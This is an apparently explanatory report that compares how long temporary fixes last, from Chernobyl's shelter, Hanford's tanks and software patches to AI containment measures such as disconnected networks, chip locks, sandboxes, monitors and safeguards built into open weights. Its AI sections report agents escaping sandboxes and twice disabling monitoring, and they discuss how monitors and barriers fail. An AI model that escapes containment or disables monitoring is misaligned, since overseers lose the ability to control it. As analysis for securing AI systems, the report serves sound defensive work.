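Emptying the tanks completely has gone slowly. An agreement between the federal government and Washington State originally set a deadline of 2018, which a 2010 settlement moved to 2040. By 2025, operators had emptied a little over twenty of the 149 single-shell tanks. The waste goes into double-shell tanks, which have limited room. One of those began leaking into the space between its shells, so operators had to empty it too. The plant that turns waste into glass for permanent disposal has been under construction since 2002, and it treated its first radioactive waste only in October 2025. That year the Department of Energy estimated the remaining cost of cleaning up the whole Hanford site at $364 billion to $589 billion, much of it for tank waste.

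### How the damage happens

Corrosion affected all three sites, but average rates are a poor guide to when a structure will fail. Gramotkin and colleagues report that steel in the Chernobyl shelter loses up to 40 to 50 micrometers a year, or at most about two millimeters in forty years. They put the general service life of the metal at 80 years. The beams could therefore have lasted for decades more, but their supports were likely to fail much sooner. At Hanford, the usual concern is cracking. Welding left stresses in the early tank liners, and nitrates in the waste can crack stressed steel even when it has lost little of its thickness. Builders of the later double-shell tanks heated the finished steel to relieve those stresses.

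The designers had never considered many of the loads that did the damage. The architects of the Chernobyl reactor building did not expect its west wall to hold up a second roof after an explosion. Hanford's operators loaded some tanks with waste radioactive enough to boil from its own heat. In 1965, steam pressure under the liner of one tank, A-105, pushed its steel floor up by about eight feet. The most recent case is the drone strike on the arch, whose hundred-year design life rested on the strong assumption that conditions would stay roughly as its designers had imagined.

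How much of the damage could be repaired depended on access. In New Orleans, cranes could lift out the pumps for repair and put them back. Hanford's tanks lie under several feet of soil, and the only openings are pipes, some just a few inches wide. Operators can lower cameras and pumps through these, but nobody has a practical way to reline a tank full of radioactive sludge. Chernobyl's concrete-filled rooms are also hard to reach for repair, and so are parts of the new arch. Painters can recoat the Eiffel Tower every ten years or so, the EBRD's Balthasar Lindauer told Kyiv Post, but radiation rules this out for the arch, so its designers relied on dry air to protect the steel. The drying system no longer works, and the steel now depends on coatings that will expire within a few years, which is the main reason for the 2030 deadline. Engineers plan to lay new cladding over much of the old,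 and workers will need shielding and short shifts.

The stopgap itself was not the only cause of the long delays. At Chernobyl, having a roof over the reactor probably explains part of the nine years between the Alliance report and the start of the main repairs, because it reduced the pressure on the government to pay for a better one. But Ukraine could not pay for the work alone, and donors had to agree on a plan and raise the money. In New Orleans, the contract dispute is enough to explain about two years of the delay. At Hanford, the glass plant proved much harder to design than anyone had expected.

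Some of the waiting was sensible. Gramotkin and colleagues found that rushing to build the arch would have exposed workers to large radiation doses. Strengthening the old shelter first made a pause of 10 to 15 years acceptable, but waiting more than 20 years would have raised the total dose again. The arch was in place eight years after the strengthening ended, well within those limits. There is no such margin left for the dismantling, and each extension relies on repairs that engineers chose because they needed to last only about 15 years.

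### Lasting well and being hard to replace

Age alone does not show that a structure was well built. The 1986 shelter has lasted partly because it is mostly heavy concrete and steel, and its walls and roof need no electricity to stay up. When strikes on a nearby town cut power to the arch for three hours in October 2025, the shelter's concrete was unaffected. The arch is far better engineered, but it needs working fans, dryers and seals to last its planned hundred years. The New Orleans works needed even more. They needed pumps, because closing the gates without them could have flooded the city with its own rain, and crews who could get everything running at short notice after most of the equipment had stood idle for months.

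Damage is also easier to catch when it is visible. Everyone could see the hole in the arch, and donors were discussing repairs within weeks, although the extent of the damage wasn't confirmed until the IAEA's mission nine months later. Leaks at Hanford can go unnoticed for years because the tanks are underground. In 2013, the Department of Energy acknowledged that tank T-111 was leaking. Its analysts had missed the slow fall in the level because they compared measurements over too short a period. In 2019 they noticed a drop in another tank, B-109, and took about two years to confirm a leak of roughly three and a half gallons a day. Such a tank is close to a silent failure, since it still counts as storage while some of its contents soak into the soil.

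Structures can also stay in use for reasons unrelated to their quality. Hanford's tanks remain in use because the waste has almost nowhere else to go. The old Chernobyl shelter remains because taking it apart could release radioactive dust, and the arch that would contain the dust is broken. Part of the old building also sticks out beyond the arch, and according to Chornobyl NPP's *New Contract Signed to Enhance Safety of the NSC–Shelter Complex* (2026), the whole complex can't run without some of the rooms there. The plant therefore has to strengthen that part, but it plans to pull down an unused section of the turbine hall next to it.

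The New Orleans gates were in service for the shortest time of the three, and by most standards they were the most successful stopgap. They held back water that came and went, so contractors could build permanent stations nearby and then remove the gates. At Chernobyl and Hanford, the hazard stayed inside the structure. The crews who enclosed the reactor in 1986 had little choice about leaving it there, but doing so determined where any later crew would have to work.

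## How long do quick software fixes last?

A program would run the same way for decades if everything around it stayed the same, but that rarely happens. Attackers learn new techniques, and administrators change settings. Most programs rely on software that other people maintain, known as dependencies, and an update to a dependency can change how a fix behaves. Engineers who know why a fix is there move to other jobs.

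A fix can stay in place after it has stopped protecting anyone. For example, OpenAI's July repair closed one route, but the company's agents got out through another. Most software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can check fairly easily whether a fix is still in the code, but someone usually has to attack it to learn whether it still works.

### Shortcuts that programmers called temporary

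Programmers sometimes leave comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores, admitting that the code beside them is a stopgap. These comments often begin with "HACK" or "TODO". Researchers call them self-admitted technical debt, because software engineers use the term technical debt for a shortcut that saves time now but makes later work harder. Researchers can use a project's history to find the day a comment appeared and the day, if any, that someone deleted it.

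Potdar and Shihab did this for four large projects in 2014 (*FIXME*, 2022), and Maldonado and colleagues did it for five in 2017 (*An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types*, 2021). *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) covers 49 projects, and *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) covers programs that scientists use in research. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026), Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif compared 477 projects: 159 built on large language models, 159 that used other kinds of machine learning, and 159 that used neither.

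| Study | Share of comments removed | Time in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 26 to 64 percent, depending on the project | – |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 41 to 91 percent, depending on the project | Averages of 82 to 613 days for removed comments |
| *Evidence is All We Need* | Under 39 percent overall | Over 1,000 days for a fifth of removed comments |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | 49 to 56 percent, depending on the type of project | Medians of 401 to 776 days for all comments |
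| *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* | – | Average of about 690 days for removed comments |

These figures vary too much to give one typical lifespan for a quick fix. Very roughly, a programmer's stopgap seems about as likely to be removed as to stay, and those that are removed often last months and sometimes years first.

Some of the spread comes from how researchers counted. In *Evidence is All We Need*, more than 61 percent of all comments were never removed, but only a fifth of the projects had left more than 60 percent in place. A few projects with very many comments must therefore account for much of the total. Averages that cover only removed comments also make stopgaps look shorter-lived than they are, because they leave out every comment still in place. Selvanayagam and colleagues avoided this with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that also counts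 cases that have not yet ended.

The comments are an imperfect guide to the shortcuts. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the comments that their software had flagged and found that 44 percent did not describe a shortcut. Programmers have little reason to delete ordinary comments, so these errors may well have lengthened the measured survival times. Some programmers had also finished the work but left the "TODO" in place. Other shortcuts may have disappeared by accident when someone rewrote the code around them, since *An Exploratory Study* cites research in which programmers mentioned the shortcut in only 8 percent of the changes that removed one.

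Most of these shortcuts were not emergency measures either, so a stopgap can apparently become permanent without a crisis. Potdar and Shihab found no correlation between time pressure and the number of shortcuts that programmers admitted to, and they found that experienced developers had introduced most of them.

Selvanayagam and colleagues found that programmers had removed fewer than 5 percent of the first shortcuts in files, compared with about half of all admitted shortcuts, though the flagging errors leave the exact figure in doubt. They think later code comes to depend on the first shortcut, which makes it too much work to revisit. The same kind of dependence keeps old national emergencies in force.

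Some comments included a condition for removing the fix. One read "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", referring to a software library that another team maintains. That condition is clearer than those in many emergency laws, but a comment can't alert anyone when the update arrives, so a programmer has to come across it and check.

Programmers seem to do most of their cleaning up early. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) tracks problems that automated tools detected in 31 open-source and two large industrial systems. Only 23 percent of the problems lasted 100 days, but those that did tended to stay for a long time. Programmers may fix the easy problems first, so this doesn't prove that age makes a problem harder to remove. Either way, a stopgap still in place after a few months will probably stay much longer.

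AI now writes much new code, and some of its mistakes also persist. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues examined about 302,600 changes that AI coding assistants had made to public projects in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026). Of the problems they could trace to those changes, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version. Nearly nine in ten of the problems they identified were untidy code rather than errors or security flaws. Many of the changes were recent, so developers had not had long to fix the problems.

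### Switches left in the code

Developers of large software projects often put a new feature behind a switch, called a feature toggle, so that they can turn the feature off quickly if it causes trouble. Once the feature is stable, they are supposed to delete the switch. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced every switch she could identify in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The records covered about eight and a half years of Kubernetes and five of GitLab.

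Developers had removed 448 of the 603 switches added to Kubernetes (74 percent) and 3,038 of the 3,442 added to GitLab (88 percent). The Kubernetes share is probably too high, because it includes switches that developers deleted and re-entered the same day during reorganizations. Half of the Kubernetes switches lasted at least 734 days, and half of the GitLab ones at least 185. Kubernetes releases a new version about every quarter and GitLab every month, so a typical switch lasted about six releases in both projects. This suggests that when developers remove switches depends more on the number of releases than on the number of days that have passed.

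Eight switches in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had already lasted longer than any switch ever removed from the same project. Tërnava calls these de facto permanent. One of them controls a Kubernetes feature that has been in its earliest test stage since 2019. She says the usual cause is neglect, with nobody remembering months later why a switch exists or who owns it. Kubernetes developers try to prevent this by writing an owner's name and a planned removal version beside some switches, and some teams require developers to delete an old switch before adding a new one.

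Each old switch adds another combination of settings that testers ought to try, and a forgotten one can let somebody turn off a protection that everyone assumes is always on. Still, developers removed most of the switches in both projects, a better record than most of the studies of admitted shortcuts found. It probably helped that the removal was planned from the start.

### The year-2000 workaround

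Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. As 2000 approached, organizations realized that their computers might read "00" as 1900. The thorough repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing every program and file that held a date. A quicker workaround kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. With a "pivot year" of 20, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It works until January 1, 2020, which it reads as January 1, 1920. The security company Sophos explains that programmers could use the same trick to put off the problem by one year or by twenty.

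In early January 2020, New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards. NY1 (2020) reported that, according to the city's transportation department, the payment software "was configured to end on January 1, 2020" and the manufacturer, Parkeon, had never changed the date. Other cities using the same software had similar trouble. The department sent trained officers to update all 14,000 meters by hand, and they finished on January 7 (Hackaday, 2020).

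Many people blamed the old workaround, which Hackaday considers plausible, though it found no confirmation from the manufacturer. The city's account would also fit an ordinary end date that someone set and forgot. Either way, anyone who read the settings could have predicted the day of the failure years earlier. A pivot year gives the exact date of failure to anyone who still knows it is there, whereas engineers at Hanford could only estimate when a tank would leak.

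More of these dates are coming. In the database product D3, the pivot is normally 30, so the program reads 8/1/31 as a date in 1931. Cram (2025), in *SET-DATE-WINDOW to adjust the pivot point for a 2-digit year*, reposted instructions for changing the pivot because 2030 was getting closer and customers were asking about it. His own system now uses 60, which postpones the failure by thirty years and in effect renews a temporary measure, as a legislature might. With that setting, a two-digit year such as 45 can no longer mean 1945, which could matter for an older customer's date of birth.

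### Patches that close one route

A patch is a change to a program that repairs a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, has examined how often attackers get around patches. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch. Maddie Stone, then on the team, compared each newly discovered zero-day with flaws already public.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that six of that year's 24 zero-days were closely related to flaws that someone had already disclosed. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of their code. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of these were variants of zero-days from 2021. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) counted 17 variants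 among the 41 zero-days detected in all of 2022.

Google still publishes yearly zero-day totals. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but they don't say how many were variants. The 2022 share is nearly four years old and may have changed since.

Stone's figures show how many detected attacks reused an old flaw. They don't include the many patched flaws that attackers never exploited again, so they don't show that 40 percent of patches fail. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a failure rate because it starts from the patches. It covers 25,113 flaws in open-source software for which a public database listed at least one patch. In 641 cases, or about 2.6 percent, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 the fix introduced a new bug.

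The true rate is probably higher, because a failed patch is often recorded as a new entry in the database instead of being added to the old one. For example, Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) reports that Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on July 8, 2025, and that by July 18 attackers were using variants that got around the patches. Microsoft gave those variants their own numbers. Even so, the two sets of figures are compatible, because most patches may hold while attackers concentrate on the minority that don't.

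A rushed patch often leaves the underlying flaw in place because developers learn about the flaw from a demonstration of one attack, and the quickest response is to make that demonstration fail. In two of the 2022 cases, in Windows and in Google's Chromium browser code, developers blocked the path that the demonstration took, and attackers then reached the same flaw by a different path.

Qi and colleagues describe a small example from Linux. The program read a number from a disk and set aside memory for that many entries, so an enormous number could cause trouble. The first patch rejected any number above a fixed maximum. But the program stored the number in a form that could be negative, so a large enough value became negative and passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed one line so that the number could no longer be negative. An iPhone flaw that attackers exploited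 in 2022 had a similar history, since Apple's earlier patch had checked the upper limit of a size but not the lower one.

An incomplete patch can help attackers, because open-source developers publish their changes. Anyone can read the first patch, work out what it was meant to stop and look for what it missed. Developers finished 336 of the incomplete fixes within a day, but 37 took more than a month, and four of those took more than a year. During that time, users who had installed the first patch had good reason to think they were safe.

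Some patches work until a later change undoes them. In 2013, developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser. Someone undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. A regression test, which automatically checks that an old bug has not come back, might have caught the change the day it was made. Stone estimates that better patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022.

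She also acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with repairing a flaw completely. The sensible compromise is often to do both in turn. Chamilo, an online teaching system, had a flaw that let intruders upload harmful files. Its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, then released a proper fix sixteen days later that filtered the files. Qi and colleagues found only 16 records of this kind among the 1,646 flaws with several patches, though projects may use workarounds more often without recording them as patches.

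Developers may have less time for the second step in future. According to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched*, the security company Rapid7 counted twice as many serious flaws disclosed in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. AI could also help check whether a patch is complete. Qi and colleagues tested several older detection models on this task, and all were right less than half the time. The researchers left out large language models because these might have seen the answers in training, so the result may not hold for the tools developers use now.

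### Ten emergency directives that ended

Emergency software measures can also end in an orderly way. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue an emergency directive that requires civilian federal agencies to address an urgent threat, for example by installing a patch. In January 2026, it closed ten directives issued between 2019 and 2024, the most it had ever closed at one time, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

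Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA reviewed every active directive and gave two reasons for the closures. Either agencies had carried out the required actions, or Binding Operational Directive 22-01 now covered those actions. This standing order requires agencies to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, within strict deadlines. CISA also said it is expected by law to limit emergency directives to the "shortest time possible", according to mesazona's *CISA retires 10 emergency cyber orders in rare bulk closure* (2026).

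The directives had an advantage over many emergency laws because they required specific actions that agencies could finish and CISA could check. Closing them didn't remove any protection, since installed patches stay installed. CISA could also move the duties that still mattered into the standing order, so some of the emergency requirements became permanent in a more general form, as happened with several of the national emergencies that formally ended.

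The closures came fairly late. The oldest directives had been open for at least six years, and the standing order dates from November 2021. It is unlikely that all ten became unnecessary in the same month, and some had probably been ready to close for years before the review.

### When the mathematics turns out to be weak

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company independently to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. According to their joint statement, these weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods and "have always existed". The affected software was working as designed, but it gave less protection than its users believed.

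This cryptography was not a quick fix. Cryptographers trust a method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, a much harsher test than most emergency patches get. But such a method has withstood only the attackers who have tried so far, and AI models are a new kind of attacker.

The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly to the government and consulted it about what to publish. Both companies will move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, and will move their critical systems sooner.

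The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't yet tell which of their own systems are exposed or how difficult an attack would be. The National Security Agency (NSA) had warned earlier that week of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. That sounds more alarming than the companies' statement, but both could be right if an attack is difficult now and likely to get easier.

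Until the move is complete, the companies are relying partly on secrecy. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Secrecy may not last long, because other laboratories could make the same discoveries. The companies cite that possibility as a reason to continue their research. The NSA had asked them to suspend the research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

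Switching to the new standards will protect only what people encrypt from then on. If someone has already recorded messages that rely on the weak methods, no later update can protect those copies.

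## For AI, does physical isolation hold up better than software controls?

Physical isolation probably holds up better than software controls for keeping thieves away from a model's weights and for keeping agents off the internet. Much of its appeal is that outsiders can't copy traffic from a network with no outside link, so they can't read it even if the encryption is broken. Isolation does much less against customers who misuse a model through its ordinary service, and nothing once a developer has published the weights. The evidence is also uneven, because software controls on AI are used every day and have many known failures, while the strictest physical designs mostly haven't been built.

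### Walls, cables, power and chips

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed public plans for isolating a leading AI developer. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. A developer at this level should be able to withstand a state-backed operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

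The plan centers on a network with no outside connections, which may link several guarded sites over encrypted lines. Within it, the machines that handle the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved code can run. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how much data can leave per second. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about two and a half years. The cap slows theft even if nobody detects it, but it depends on the weights being much larger than the answers and results that legitimately leave.

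A disconnected network still needs new data and software, and someone has to bring them in. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area for automated checks and human review, but they consider reliable detection of hostile content an open research problem. People can also carry information out, so isolation would not stop a researcher from carrying out a model's harmful plan elsewhere. Their draft deals mainly with human attackers and leaves measures specific to a misbehaving model to later versions, although many of the same barriers would hinder both.

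Guards, vetted staff and shielded rooms protect the machines themselves from theft and tampering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running finished models, connected through data diodes. These let data through in only one direction, typically because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. RAND thinks such buildings are possible with existing technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other work. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) lists similar drawbacks, including having to tolerate delays and interruptions in service. Fixed software should prevent most configuration drift, but it also makes flaws slower to fix.

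Official American guidance on AI data center security is incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computers but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling to later work.

A developer can also store weights on disconnected drives. This suits a model that nobody is using, such as one withdrawn after an incident. The protection ends when someone loads the model, and it doesn't cover any copies the developer forgot to move.

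Cutting the power is the crudest barrier and one of the easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a data center from its main and backup power supplies, which inspectors could confirm from its power draw or perhaps with thermal imaging. This would also stop any hospital or bank software running in the same building, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing. Cutting power to one building would not affect a copy of the model in another.

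Chip-level locks would block unauthorized work in the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each AI chip, so that an attacker who disables one still faces the rest. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes putting one supervising processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

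Neither design is close to widespread use. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated the ones that treaties would need most, including chips that count their own computations, as the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. He also thinks a treaty needs hardware that reliably reveals tampering, and that making hardware tamper-proof is the wrong goal.

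American law may soon take the more modest step of requiring checks on where advanced chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill in early December 2026. According to *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, the text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. The bill could help the government find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop a model running on them.

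### Code, settings and training

Software controls cover much more of a model's daily activity than physical isolation does. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and access rights limit what an account may do there. Neither is much help if an agent finds a flaw in the sandbox or obtains someone else's password. Monitors can catch an agent that has got past both, but they don't stop it unless a person or an automated system acts on the alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data center. It adds that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment.

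Misuse filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers, address a danger that physical isolation does little to prevent, since the person misusing the model may be a paying customer. These filters work only while the model is run by the developer or someone else who wants them. Refusals trained into the model remain when its weights are copied, but a user may find wording that gets past them, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training.

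Most of what companies call isolation also depends on software. OpenAI's stricter controls for Astra include isolated testing environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and sandboxed execution, all of which usually rely on code and settings. Two "separate" networks in a data center often share cables and switches, with only a configuration file keeping them apart. In the Anthropic tests that reached real companies in 2026, a single configuration mistake connected a supposed simulation to the internet. A network with no outside cable or radio link would have stayed isolated even if every setting had been wrong.

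Even the strict physical designs depend partly on software. The enclaves in the SL5 draft need a program that decides which code may run. Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a secure area in a different processor to protect their memory. Vendors generally don't claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attack.

### The barriers side by side

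The table gives rough judgments based on the published designs and the incidents of 2026. The costs for monitors and misuse filters are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures.

| Barrier | Usual way it fails | Does failure show? | Repair time | Running cost | Who can switch it off | Does one flaw defeat every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected network | Someone adds a link or brings in hostile data | A link, if someone looks; hostile data, often not | Hours for a link, longer for infected machines | High, because work is slower | Staff on site | Rarely |
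| Guarded data center | Insiders | Break-ins usually, insiders often not | Days for access rules, years for a building | High | Site managers | Rarely |
| Offline weights | A forgotten copy, or theft of the drive | Often not | None after a theft | Low | Whoever keeps the drives | No |
| Power cut-off | Backup power, or a copy elsewhere | Usually | Minutes to hours | Low until used | Site operator | No |
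| Chip-level lock | Design flaw or physical attack | Depends on the design | Weeks for its software, years for the chip | Probably low | Whoever issues licenses | Often, on chips of the same design |
| Sandbox | Software flaw or wrong setting | Only with monitoring | Hours to weeks | Low to moderate | Administrators | Often |
| Access rights | Stolen passwords, old exceptions | Often not | Minutes, once noticed | Low | Administrators | Only where accounts share rights |
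| Monitor | Misses new behavior, or someone disables it | Often not | Hours to weeks | About 20 percent of the computing it watches | Developer, and sometimes an agent | Often |
| Misuse filter | Unusual wording | Sometimes | Days to weeks | About 1 percent in a recent version | Developer | Often, until an update |
| Trained refusal | Unusual wording or further training | Rarely | Weeks; never for published copies | Almost none | Anyone with the weights | Usually |

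The clearest advantage of the physical barriers is that an AI agent can't remove them by itself. OpenAI's agents twice disabled monitoring within a week in October 2026, but to get a cable plugged in, an agent would have to persuade or trick a person. The SL5 draft makes that harder by requiring two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, which also makes accidents less likely.

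Chip-level locks are physical, but as with software, a single design flaw can affect every copy, because all chips of the same model share a design. A company can often patch software on thousands of servers in a day, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a flaw in a chip's security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A lock whose own software can be updated avoids some of that cost but gives attackers another way in.

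Engineers usually guard against shared flaws by mixing products. The SL5 draft specifies two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line between sites, so that a fault in one does not expose the traffic. Mixing suppliers may not protect against cryptographic weaknesses like those that AI companies announced in December, because both devices may rely on the same mathematics.

The inconvenience of physical barriers creates pressure to weaken them over time. People who work on a disconnected network deal with it every day, and a temporary link for one urgent project would save them a lot of trouble. If nobody removes the link, the network is no longer isolated, even if people still call it that. The software controls that cause almost no inconvenience face less of this pressure, but they are also among the easiest to get around.

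### A hazard that grows

Nuclear containment has an advantage over AI containment because radioactive material decays. Half of any quantity of caesium-137, one of the main hazards in reactor waste, decays in about 30 years, so a tank that lasts 60 years holds only a quarter of its original caesium by the end. Some materials last far longer (plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to halve), but they do not grow more dangerous as AI models do.

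AI developers use the same kinds of sandbox and monitor for successive models, and each new model is usually better at finding software flaws. A sandbox with a flaw that only a very skilled attacker would notice may hold for three generations of models and fail with the fourth, even though its code has not changed. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for a sandbox than for a waste tank, because the record comes from less capable models. A sandbox that has held completely can also fail completely when a single new model is released, with no earlier warning sign like rust on a tank.

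Developers and officials now largely accept this. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing agents. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review.

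Rules with fixed numbers age in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari cites a finding that the computing used for the leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would mean a 64-fold increase in three years. If that continues, more and more models will cross the threshold. Better training methods also let developers get more out of each operation, so some dangerous models may stay below it. A limit built into chips would have the same problem and be much harder to change.

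The argument has exceptions. A model in storage does not improve by itself, but people may find better ways to use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how a little extra training, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised. Theft of an old model also matters less once similar models are free to download, and *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. Newer models may also be less likely to try to escape. Anthropic's latest models left a weakened test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, though that could change with the next release.

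Some barriers depend very little on how capable the model is. If no cable connects a machine to the network, better hacking skills won't help an agent send data through one. The cap on outbound data may become more effective if models get larger, because there is more to copy, but it would become less effective if developers fit the same abilities into much smaller files. The growing hazard is therefore a strong reason to update sandboxes and monitors, but a weaker reason to change one-way links and physical disconnection.

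### Can better models strengthen the barriers?

Defenders get the better models too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will let its safeguards keep pace. There is some evidence that this can work, since OpenAI's own red-teaming agents found the sandbox flaws it repaired during the September pause. People working without these agents would probably have taken longer.

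That shows models can find holes, but not that they have found all of them. A defender has to close every useful route because an escaping agent needs only one. The developer has some advantages, since it can read the source code, repeat an attack thousands of times and test a new model before giving it wider access. These help only if the company waits for the results. In July, OpenAI resumed testing before it understood the first break-in, and a better model would not have prevented that decision.

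A model that monitors another model may also share its blind spots, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. The October practices recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family. They also advise developers to treat whatever a monitored agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor. Both precautions make sense, though they add cost and delay.

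Mathematical proof is a more promising form of the reply. RAND's design uses formal methods, which prove that a component follows its specification, for the parts where mistakes would matter most. If the specification is right and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, even a more skilled attacker will find no flaw in that component. Better AI models could make such proofs easier to write. But it is hard to prove much about a whole data center with its staff and suppliers, so the method suits small, simple components such as a gateway between two networks.

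A model can help write a software patch in minutes, but chips take years to design and replace. Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI companies must approach chipmakers early in the design process, because they can't gain influence over the design later. Better AI may therefore help developers keep sandboxes and monitors up to date as new models arrive, but it can do less to improve a chip that is already in a server.

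### Safeguards inside published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's sandbox, monitors or misuse filter. The remaining protection is whatever the developer built into the weights, and a downloader can try to remove it through further training (fine-tuning).

Most attempts to make such safeguards last have done poorly. TamperBench cites a review that found a wide gap between claimed and tested durability. Papers that propose a defense often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments to the weights), but the best defenses last only several hundred when outside researchers attack them. Inventors naturally test the attacks they had in mind, much as a rushed patch blocks the one demonstration its developer has seen. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk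 Management Framework* still reported that readily available safeguards typically fail when people modify a model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A simple program flagged any document with two or more terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of all documents, while a milder one used a small AI model to recheck some of them. The recheck used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did.

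The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject. The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the best defenses that developers add after training. Extra training on harmless encyclopedia text also left the filter's effect intact, though it quickly undid one of those later defenses.

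There are several reasons for caution. The models were small and deliberately not competitive with the best of their size, so a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure recall better than the ability to do laboratory work. One attack run took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could use far more computing time. The filter also did little when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, though they note that someone who already has that passage may gain little from the model. Combining the filter with a later defense helped against some attacks, but no combination they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together.

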